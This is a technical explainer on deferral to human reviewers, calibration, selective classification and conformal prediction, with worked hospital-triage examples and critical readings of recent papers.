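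Many of these reviewers were artificial. One CIFAR-10 reviewer was always right on some classes and guessed on the rest. A more realistic test used real people's labels to simulate an average human annotator, which was 95.2% accurate alone. The separately trained system was 95.1% accurate and decided 79% of images automatically, so it saved labour without improving accuracy. The jointly trained system was 96.3% accurate, about one point better than the annotator, but decided only 52% of images automatically. Which system is better depends on the cost of a review, which this comparison did not include.

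Mozannar and Sontag also ran tests on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy depended on whether the image showed support devices. A deferral rule that also estimated the radiologist's accuracy did better than a threshold on the classifier's confidence alone. The improvement disappeared when the radiologist was equally accurate on both kinds of image, as the theory predicts. Joint training still had a small advantage in that case.

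A deferral system can also have a larger gap in error rates between groups than either the classifier or the reviewer alone. On a set of tweets, the classifier's false-positive rate for offensive language was 0.23 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. This gap was 0.03 for a simulated reviewer and 0.45 for the system that deferred to whichever of the two was more confident. Joint training did not significantly reduce the system's gap.

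### Adding a deferral rule to an existing model

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually cannot retrain it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a deferral rule for a fixed model. The researchers restate Chow's rule for a fallible expert, so that the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. The calculation that gave 1.7% and 44% is a case of this rule. They note that simple thresholds on a model's scores can fail when the experts are specialized or the data shift. Their method compares how typical a case is of those the model handles well with how typical it is of those the expert handles well. It was competitive with existing methods, was more robust when they corrupted the data, and let them change the deferral rate without retraining.

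Learned rules can also do worse than uncertainty thresholds. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They measured accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on the images that each system kept. Both learned methods deferred well at lower rates, but performance fell once one deferred more than about 15% of images and the other more than about 40%. Small changes to the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

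Thresholds on the ordinary network's confidence, on SWAG and on a variational Bayesian network worked as intended, with accuracy rising as more images were deferred. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell as more images were deferred. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, only the thresholds on SWAG and the variational network still worked. The researchers considered the variational network's threshold impractical to tune because its uncertainties were so small and tightly bunched. No model classified photographs from a camera absent from the training data well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

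These results favour uncertainty thresholds under distribution shift, but they are not conclusive. Wundram and Baumgartner used one data set, and their learned methods applied a fixed penalty for deferral without using any reviewer's decisions. They therefore did not test the main advantage of learning to defer, which is identifying the cases a particular reviewer judges well. Learning to defer is most likely to beat a fixed threshold when the reviewer's accuracy varies in ways that can be predicted from the input, there are enough past decisions to learn this pattern, and new cases resemble the old ones.

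### The data that learning to defer needs

Each training record needs the case, the true outcome and the reviewer's decision. The outcome has to come from a source other than the reviewer, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. If the reviewer's opinion also serves as the true label, the reviewer will always be counted as right, and the best learned rule is to defer everything.

Collecting the reviewer's decisions can be expensive. In the test with human annotators, Mozannar and Sontag used annotations for 5,000 images, trained a network to predict where the annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing annotations for another 50,000. With several experts, standard training needs every expert's answer on every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one randomly chosen expert about each case, and are more likely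 to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries, though it still requires the true outcome for every case.

The reviewer's accuracy also depends on the information they have. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choose both an expert and any extra information to acquire for that expert. The information is worth acquiring when it reduces the expected loss by more than its cost. In the cost example, suppose a further test costs 20 and reduces the share of ill patients the reviewer misses from 10% to 2%. This lowers the expected loss by $80p$, so the test is worth ordering above a risk of 25%. With the test, review is worthwhile up to a risk of 57% instead of 44%.

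A record of past decisions can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a reviewer with these rates misses 10% of ill patients all morning, the probability of illness below which the system should clear a patient rises from 3.0% to 4.1%.

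Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a running record of whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. Their system was more accurate than standard learning to defer in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the reviewers were simulated. In practice, the record covers only deferred cases that someone later verifies. A hospital that learns the true diagnosis weeks later could not use the record to detect a reviewer tiring over a single morning.

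## Why calibrated probabilities can still defer the wrong cases

The second premise of the argument for deferral was that errors are concentrated among the uncertain cases. Calibration does not ensure this. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, but a system chooses which cases to defer first by ranking them by confidence, starting with the least confident.

### Accuracy at each automation rate

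Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. It gives 96% confidence to 500 scans, 70% to 300 and 55% to 200, and all three figures match its accuracy. The accuracy curve plots how often the system is right on the cases it keeps, for each automation rate:

| Automation rate | Random order | Order by confidence | Perfect order | Gap between confidence and perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
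| 50% | 80% | 96% | 100% | 4 points |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 100% | 14 points |
| 90% | 80% | 83% | 89% | 6 points |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Exaggerated confidence alone does not change the order of the cases, as with the overconfident predictor in the earlier example. If this classifier's confidence levels were 99.9%, 97% and 90% instead, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.17, but its accuracy curve would stay the same.

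The perfect order puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$ and an automation rate $c$, it gives an accuracy of

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between this bound and a real accuracy curve. Averaged over all automation rates, the gap is 0.062 for the example above and would be 0.179 if the scans were ordered at random. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If the 300 scans with 70% confidence really are indistinguishable, no score could separate the 210 correct labels from the 90 wrong ones.

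### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Label noise, meaning outcomes that nobody could predict from the input.
- Limited model capacity, which causes mistakes that a better classifier would avoid.
- Ranking error, which occurs when the system keeps cases it is likely to get wrong and defers cases it is likely to get right.
- Finite-sample error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ test cases.
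- Practical faults, chiefly incomplete training and distribution shift.

If $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's label for case $x$ is right, the ranking error at automation rate $c$ is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x) \mid x \text{ in the best share } c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x) \mid x \text{ kept}\big]$$

The five terms overlap, so they do not divide the gap into exact shares. The printed formula for the capacity term is also flawed, because it can equal zero when the classifier makes a plain mistake. The bound holds if that term instead measures the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, as the paper's text describes it.

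They tested the effect of calibration on CIFAR-100 with three networks of increasing size. These figures come from an earlier version of the work in Rabanser's thesis:

| Method | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
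| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all the miscalibration but barely reduced the gap. Deep ensembles reduced the gap most on every network. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain training cases and adds an output for abstaining, helped slightly, though the abstention output may have contributed little to that gain. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that methods with such outputs do well because their training produces better classifiers, and gets better results by using the ordinary class scores to select cases.

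Rabanser and Papernot also tested Gemma 3, a family of small open language models from 2025, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. The larger model had the smaller gap on both sets, but a more accurate classifier has a smaller gap even if its confidence is useless. With a random order the average gap is $a \ln(1/a)$, which gives the last two columns here:

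| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap | Gap with a random order | Gap as a share of the random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4 billion weights, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12 billion weights, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model made fewer errors, but by this measure it was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Likewise, part of the ensembles' advantage in the CIFAR-100 table probably comes from higher accuracy.

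One experiment on label noise split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Some of that difference may come from hard questions rather than ambiguous ones, since disagreement doesn't distinguish the two. The gap also grew as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more heavily, and distribution shift contributed to it on cancer slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. A deferral system is therefore likely to pick the wrong cases more often when the cases are unfamiliar.

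### Why rescaling rarely changes the order

If a system decides a fixed share of cases itself, it keeps those with the highest confidence. If a correction preserves the order of cases by confidence, the system keeps the same cases and its accuracy on them doesn't change. A correction can still change how many cases the system defers if the threshold is a fixed probability. With a 90% threshold, for example, lowering every confidence can lead the system to defer more cases.

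Some calibration corrections lose part of the ranking of cases. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a bin the same probability, so the system has to choose at random which of them to defer. Rabanser's thesis recommended one kind of binning, and also vector scaling, which transforms the class scores jointly, to improve the ranking. The later paper advises against both and cites tests in which they consistently made the ranking worse.

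Temperature scaling can also change the order when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two cases:

| Raw scores for the three classes | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

The leading class has two moderately weak rivals in the top row, and one very close rival and one very weak one in the bottom row. A higher temperature raises the probabilities of the moderately weak rivals a lot but has little effect on that of the close one, so the order of the rows reverses.

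They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it looks because, in the example, the confidences cross at a temperature of about 1.7 and the new order holds at every higher temperature. The CIFAR-100 table is better evidence that swaps are rare, since the gap there never changed by more than 0.001.

### Does calibration help or harm?

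*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting a classifier's errors. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced expected calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training cases the network already classifies well, reduced it to 1.60%.

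They measured ranking by pairing right predictions with wrong ones and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. They also set the threshold so that the system kept 95% of its right predictions, and recorded how many wrong ones it kept too:

| Training method | Right prediction ranked higher | Wrong predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 41.2% |
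| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 45.9% |

Label smoothing worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence the most, because it lowered the confidence of correct predictions until it overlapped with that of wrong ones. Focal loss improved calibration and barely changed the ranking.

In the last column, though, where the system kept nearly all its correct predictions, mixup let through slightly fewer errors than ordinary training. The same was true of the three other networks tested on CIFAR-10. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, but they suggest that mixup does most of its harm among the most confident predictions. If so, it would matter most to a hospital that automates only a small share of its cases.

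When Zhu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on held-out data, it did slightly worse than no correction. Even choosing the temperature on the test set brought negligible improvement. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) later repeated the finding about calibration methods on ImageNet, a set of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. It also found that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally made it harder to detect errors on familiar ones. A hospital that adds such a method should test it for both purposes.

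Galil and colleagues (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* and, according to Rabanser and Papernot, found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. This conflicts less than it appears to with the tests by Zhu and colleagues, in which the large losses came from methods that alter training, while temperature scaling changed the results only slightly. Temperature scaling also has more opportunity to reorder cases with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with ten.

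Differences between classifiers matter far more than either effect. One of the 523 classifiers was 99% accurate when it kept 47% of the images and 95% accurate when it kept 80%. A competing network could not reach 95% whatever share of the images it kept, so no threshold would have made it suitable for a task that required 95%.

Models with similarly good average calibration scores can still have different error rates on the cases they automate. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a set of networks that classify cervical cells. Every network then had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.004 and 0.010. The error rate averaged over all automation rates was between 0.003 and 0.005 for most of them, but 0.015 and 0.018 for two. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ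 Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports this error rate before and after temperature scaling, because scaling may change the order in which cases are deferred. Other medical studies would benefit from reporting both.

### What calibration is still needed for

If only the order mattered, a hospital could ignore calibration and tune its threshold on past cases. This works until the base rate changes.

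Take the earlier costs of 1,000 for a missed illness and 10 for a perfect review, under which a system should clear patients with a risk below 1%. A clinic where 2% of patients are ill finds that patients with low and middle scores fall below that risk, so it sets the threshold between middle and high. It then installs the system at a second clinic, where 8% are ill. Ill patients get the same mix of scores at both clinics, and so do well ones. For 10,000 patients at each:

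| Score | First clinic: patients | Ill | Risk | Second clinic: patients | Ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,924 | 4 | 0.10% | 3,696 | 16 | 0.43% |
| Middle | 3,940 | 20 | 0.51% | 3,760 | 80 | 2.1% |
| High | 2,136 | 176 | 8.2% | 2,544 | 704 | 28% |

The ranking is equally good at both clinics, but the old threshold now sends home 96 ill patients instead of 24. At the second clinic, clearing the middle group costs 80,000, while reviewing it would cost 37,600. A rule that cleared a fixed share of patients would fail in the same way.

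Calibrated probabilities from the first clinic would also be wrong at the second, but staff could correct them knowing only the new base rate:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.08/0.92}{0.02/0.98} = \text{old odds} \times 4.26$$

This correction raises 0.51% to 2.1%, so the 1% threshold defers the middle group. With an uncalibrated score, staff would have to follow up patients at the second clinic to learn what risk each score corresponds to there. The correction depends on ill patients looking the same at both clinics, and on well patients doing so too. If the second clinic sees earlier stages of the disease, for instance, it needs new outcome data even with a calibrated score.

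This reply to the critics of calibration seems right, and it is compatible with their argument. A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error needs correct probabilities, but they aren't enough to make it effective. Rabanser and Papernot's gap also weights all errors equally, so a small gap doesn't guarantee little harm when a missed illness is ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Calibration among the cases the system keeps

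Deferral can also spoil calibration on the cases the system keeps. Suppose a classifier reads scans from 1,000 patients and gives each a 10% risk of illness, and 100 of them are ill. Half of the scans come from an old machine, where 80 patients are ill, and half from a new one, where 20 are. If the system keeps or defers cases by the stated risk alone, it treats all 1,000 alike and the 10% stays correct. But a rule based on disagreement within an ensemble might keep only the scans from the old machine. The patients it kept would have a stated risk of 10% and a true risk of 16%.

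Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define *selective calibration* to cover this. It requires that

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{p} = p,\ \text{kept}) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the cases it keeps. Their example is a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer, whose doctor needs to know the risk as well as the likeliest label. An ordinary deferral rule keeps the patients whose outcome is nearly certain, for whom a prediction is often least useful. Fisch and colleagues instead keep patients whose stated risk is reliable, whether it is 2% or 30%, and withhold the stated risk for the rest.

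Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier fixed and train a second network to select which cases it should handle. Since nobody knows how new data will differ, they apply many kinds of artificial distortion to the training data. The second network learns to choose cases on which the classifier remains well calibrated across the distorted sets, while keeping at least a required share of them. On image classification and lung cancer risk, this reduced calibration error, averaged over automation rates, by 18% to 25% compared with typical rules such as keeping the most confident cases. They tested the method on kinds of distortion and natural shift not used in training, but they note that success on new kinds is not guaranteed.

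Selective calibration helps a doctor who reads the probability and then decides. It does not by itself make automatic decisions safer, because a patient with a reliable risk estimate of 30% should still go to a reviewer under the losses given above.

### Differences between groups

Average accuracy can rise with deferral while one group does worse. Rabanser and Papernot cite Jones and colleagues (2021), who observed that selective classifiers can amplify disparities between groups. A small calculation shows how this can happen even when the confidence is calibrated overall. Suppose a network has learned to treat a chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung. It will be confidently wrong about some patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain yet, called group B here:

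| | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (94%) | 582 of 600 right | 20 of 40 right | 602 of 640 right |
| Low confidence (75%) | 228 of 300 right | 42 of 60 right | 270 of 360 right |
| Accuracy if the system decides every case | 90% | 62% | 87% |
| Accuracy if it defers the low-confidence cases | 97% | 50% | 94% |

Deferral raises accuracy on the automated cases from 87% to 94%, but widens the difference between the groups from 28 points to 47. The effect on patients also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who is right on 95% of the deferred cases in both groups would bring the final accuracy to 96% for group A and 77% for group B, a difference of 19 points. In this example the combined system is fairer than the classifier alone, although its automatic decisions are less fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, by contrast,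 the combined system had a larger gap than either the classifier or the reviewer. A hospital therefore has to measure both the automatic decisions and the final ones, separately for each group.

Calibrating each group separately would help because it changes the order in which the system defers cases. The probabilities for the 40 confident predictions in group B would drop from 94% to 50%, so the system would defer those cases first. At the same automation rate of 64%, accuracy on the automated cases would rise to 96%, and every patient in group B would see a reviewer. This is fairer only if review does not cause a harmful delay.

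Hospitals do not always know which groups to check. Rabanser and Papernot describe a test that can detect miscalibration without a list of groups. They train a second model to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier is miscalibrated on some kinds of case, and a better ranking for deferral is possible. On CIFAR-100, the second model had a large advantage over a single network, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over a deep ensemble. On photographs of 196 types of car, its advantage was small only over the ensemble.

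An institution could also create a difference between groups on purpose. Rabanser's thesis describes a lender that lowers its model's confidence for applicants it doesn't want, labels them "uncertain", and sends them through a slow review instead of refusing them. The thesis demonstrates a training penalty that lowers confidence in this way while leaving the predicted labels correct, so an audit of accuracy would miss it. A reliability diagram exposes the penalty, because the model becomes underconfident about those applicants. This check works only if the auditor's data include enough such applicants and the lender proves that the reported probabilities came from the model it uses.

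## Deferral rules that allow for wrong probabilities

The expected-cost rule uses only the average of the predictions from the models in a Bayesian system, so it does not defer a patient's case to a doctor just because those predictions differ.

### Why disagreement can leave the decision unchanged

Suppose 95% of the models drawn from the posterior put a patient's risk of illness at 0.2%, and the other 5% put it at 12.2%. The predictive probability is

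$$0.95 \times 0.2\% + 0.05 \times 12.2\% = 0.8\%$$

With the earlier costs of 1,000 for a missed illness and 10 for a perfect review, the system should clear patients whose risk is below 1%, so it clears this one. It would do the same if every model predicted 0.8%. Clearing a patient with risk $\theta$ has an expected cost of $1000\theta$, and the posterior mean of this cost depends only on the posterior mean of $\theta$.

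A more conservative rule might defer any patient for whom at least 5% of the models give a probability above 1%. This would mean accepting a loss of 10 for a review to avoid an expected loss of 8, which needs some justification.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of them correct. If the member with the correct theory predicts harm, the others can outvote that member. Only the most pessimistic member's estimate is certain not to understate the danger. Averaging the members' estimates can therefore give the wrong answer in a particular case, but if the weights are right, it still does better in the long run than always following the most pessimistic member.

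Distrust of the weights is a better reason for caution. If the pessimistic models deserved a weight of 6.7% instead of 5%, the average probability would reach 1%, and clearing the patient would be as good as a review. At a weight of 20%, clearing the patient would have an expected loss of 26, which is 16 more than a review. At 5%, the expected loss from a review is only 2 more than from clearing the patient. However, doubt about the weight does not by itself favour deferral. If the right weight is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the average weight is still 5%. Distrust supports deferral only if the errors tend towards overconfidence, as they did in nearly all the tests on real-world shifts described earlier.

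Choosing among many options makes overconfidence worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system searching for the best plan under an overconfident model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. A clearing rule selects patients in a similar way, since those with the lowest estimated risks include many whose risk the system has underestimated.

Some people also prefer a known risk of 0.8% to an unknown risk that averages 0.8%, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. It matters in practice when many patients share the same unknown risk. If the system clears 1,000 such patients, there is a 95% chance that about two of them are ill and a 5% chance that about 122 are. A hospital might reasonably consider 122 missed illnesses at once to be worse than 122 isolated ones. The harm per miss then depends on the number of misses, so the average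 risk is not enough to decide whether to defer.

The strongest reason to defer here is that reviews produce information. Clearing all 1,000 patients has an expected cost of 8,000, and reviewing them all costs 10,000. Suppose the hospital instead reviews the first 50, then reviews everyone else if at least two of the 50 are ill and clears everyone else if not. This policy nearly always reveals which models are right, and its expected cost is only about 2,900. This is an ordinary expected-cost calculation that counts later patients as well as the current one. It holds only if the review results arrive before the later decisions.

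### Worst cases and credal sets

A rule can be more cautious by using an upper bound on the risk instead of the average. The choice of bound is somewhat arbitrary. In the example above, 95% of the models estimate the risk at 0.2%, so a rule that uses the 90% upper bound (0.2%) clears the patient, while a rule that uses the 97.5% upper bound (12.2%) defers.

Another approach replaces model weights with a *credal set*, which is a set, usually convex, of probability distributions that a forecaster considers plausible. In *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) keep every model whose likelihood is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest likelihood any model achieves. They then report the lowest and highest probability that the remaining models give to each class.

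For the five well patients, the likelihood $(1-\theta)^5$ is highest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the surviving risks are those with $(1-\theta)^5 \ge 0.1$, which run from 0% to 37% and don't depend on a prior. The upper end falls as more well patients arrive, but it drops below 1% only after 230, while the average under a uniform prior does so after 99. With a 1% threshold, a worst-case rule would therefore defer more than twice as many patients before clearing its first one as a rule that uses this average.

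Finding all the plausible versions of a large network would normally require training many networks. Hofman and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to one class's raw score and measuring how large it can get before the likelihood of the training data falls below the allowed fraction. The method requires only the scores, so they could apply it to TabPFN and to large image models. On CIFAR-10, it balanced small sets against frequent coverage of human annotators' label distributions better than several other methods did. Methods that train several networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

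This shortcut is seriously limited for deferral because the largest allowed constant comes from the training data and is the same for every new case. With two classes, adding a constant to one score multiplies the odds of illness by a fixed factor. If that factor is 3, an upper bound of 1% corresponds to an ordinary probability of 0.34%, so the "worst-case" rule clears patients below 0.34%. The rule ranks patients exactly as the ordinary probability does and cannot treat an unfamiliar scan differently from a familiar one with the same probability. A set built from separately trained networks can distinguish between two such scans.

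### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction drops the assumption that any of the models is right. It uses past cases with known outcomes to turn a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, describe the standard version:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
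2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. Call it $q$.
4. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least $1-q$.

Suppose nine past patients have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80, and the allowed error rate is 20%. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. A new patient with a 70% chance of being well gets the set {well}, and the system clears them. A patient with a 55% chance of being well gets both labels, and the system defers. Sets can also be empty when $q$ is below one half, and Singh and colleagues defer those cases too.

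The set contains the true label at least 80% of the time. This follows from a rank argument like the one behind simulation-based calibration. If the nine past patients and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of ten ranks, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly miscalibrated, although poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more deferrals. It no longer holds after a change of scanner, because the new patient is then not exchangeable with the past ones.

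The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for deferral because it covers all patients, not just those whose cases the system decides. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors fall among patients who get one label. If 60% of patients get both labels and 40% get one, 90% coverage overall allows a quarter of the automatic decisions to be wrong.

Coverage can also be high overall but low for patients with a rare illness. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, sets that contain the truth for 900 of the 950 well patients and none of the ill ones have 90% coverage. The usual fix is to compute a separate $q$ for each class from past patients in that class, which ensures that the sets contain "ill" for at least 90% of ill patients. This guarantee also holds at a new clinic where a different share of patients are ill, provided that the ill patients there are like those at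 the old clinic.

However, the repair needs enough past cases of the illness. With eight cases and a 10% error rate, the required position is ninth, but there are only eight scores. The sets must then always include "ill", so the system cannot clear any patient. Guaranteeing that the sets miss at most 1% of ill patients requires at least 99 past cases of the illness.

Separate thresholds protect only the groups that someone has defined. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLEAR* that any method guaranteeing coverage for every individual case under any data distribution must return infinitely wide intervals. Their method aims for approximate coverage instead. It widens each interval by a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and picks the weights on held-out data. On 17 regression data sets, its intervals were on average 28% and 18% narrower than those of two calibrated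 baselines, each of which used only one type of uncertainty.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control*, which Singh and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues, limits an average loss instead of the share of sets that miss the truth. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on past case $i$ when the system clears patients below a risk threshold $\lambda$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The user chooses the highest $\lambda$ for which

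$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \text{the allowed average loss}$$

The extra $B$ counts the new case as the worst possible one. Suppose a missed illness counts as a loss of 1,000, and a hospital with 999 past patients will accept an average loss of 5 per patient from misses. The past losses may total at most 4,000, so the hospital can raise the threshold until the system would have sent home four ill patients.

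As with conformal prediction, the guarantee requires exchangeable cases and holds on average. The loss must also never increase as the rule becomes more cautious. The loss from missed illnesses meets this condition, but the loss from reviews does not, because it rises with every deferral. The method can therefore keep misses within a chosen limit, but it does not find the balance between misses and reviews that minimizes total loss.

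### A test that includes review costs

Singh and colleagues tested conformal deferral with seven types of classifier on 15 public data sets, including loan defaults, card fraud, mammography and hospital readmission. They set the loss at 10 for a missed case of the rare class and 1 for a false alarm, the same ratio as in the running example. A review costing 10 in that example would count as a loss of 0.1 here.

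The average costs they tabulate evidently leave out the cost of review. One method has an average cost of 0.021 although it defers 72% of cases, which would be possible only if a review cost less than 0.03. The last two columns add it back:

| Method | Rare cases covered | Cases deferred | Cost without reviews | With reviews at 0.1 | With reviews at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold, no deferral | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
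| Conformal, one threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Conformal, a threshold per class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Same, adjusted for costs | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

As expected, the single threshold failed on rare cases. With some classifiers, it covered fewer than 1% of the failures in a dataset of truck components. Separate thresholds restored the coverage. Deferral then clearly saved money when a review cost 0.1, but at 0.5 it made almost no difference or lost money.

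Singh and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. When a review costs 0.5, they report a cost of 0.313 with deferral and 0.510 without it, but the 0.510 conflicts with the 0.340 they also report for the same method. All of these costs assume that the reviewer is always right, and the comparison omits the simplest competitor, an expected-cost rule with one threshold for clearing cases and another for treating them. The study provides good evidence for separate class thresholds but only weak evidence that conformal deferral reduces costs.

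### An agent that asks a mentor

The rules so far decide one case at a time. An *agent* takes a series of actions whose effects accumulate, and some mistakes may be irreversible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent for this setting. It keeps a posterior over models of the world and another over models of a human mentor. At each step it does the following:

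1. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept. It prefers the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from the posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
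4. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. This holds even if nobody has told the agent what the event is.

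The proof uses a world model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can count against this model before the event, so its weight stays in a constant ratio $c$ to the weight of the true model. A large enough $\beta$ keeps it in the set, where it gives any plan that causes the event a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most

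$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\, w}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. If $c$ and $w$ are both 1%, keeping this probability below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.9999%. The agent would then have to consider nearly every model it has, and it would avoid harmless novelties as well as disasters. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes, and the calculation is infeasible except with very simple sets of models.

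Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, tie requests for help directly to disagreement among the agent's models. The agent only imitates a demonstrator. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of its top models assigns to that action, and the rest of the time it asks for help. If one model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to the demonstrator's two possible actions, and another assigns 50% to each, the agent takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%.

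They tried this on an artificial travel agency with three fussy clients and about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. About 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps involved a client's request, and the agent asked for help on about 487 of those, or 4%. No client left in any of 20 runs. However, the demonstrator was one of the models, so the test met the theory's main assumption.

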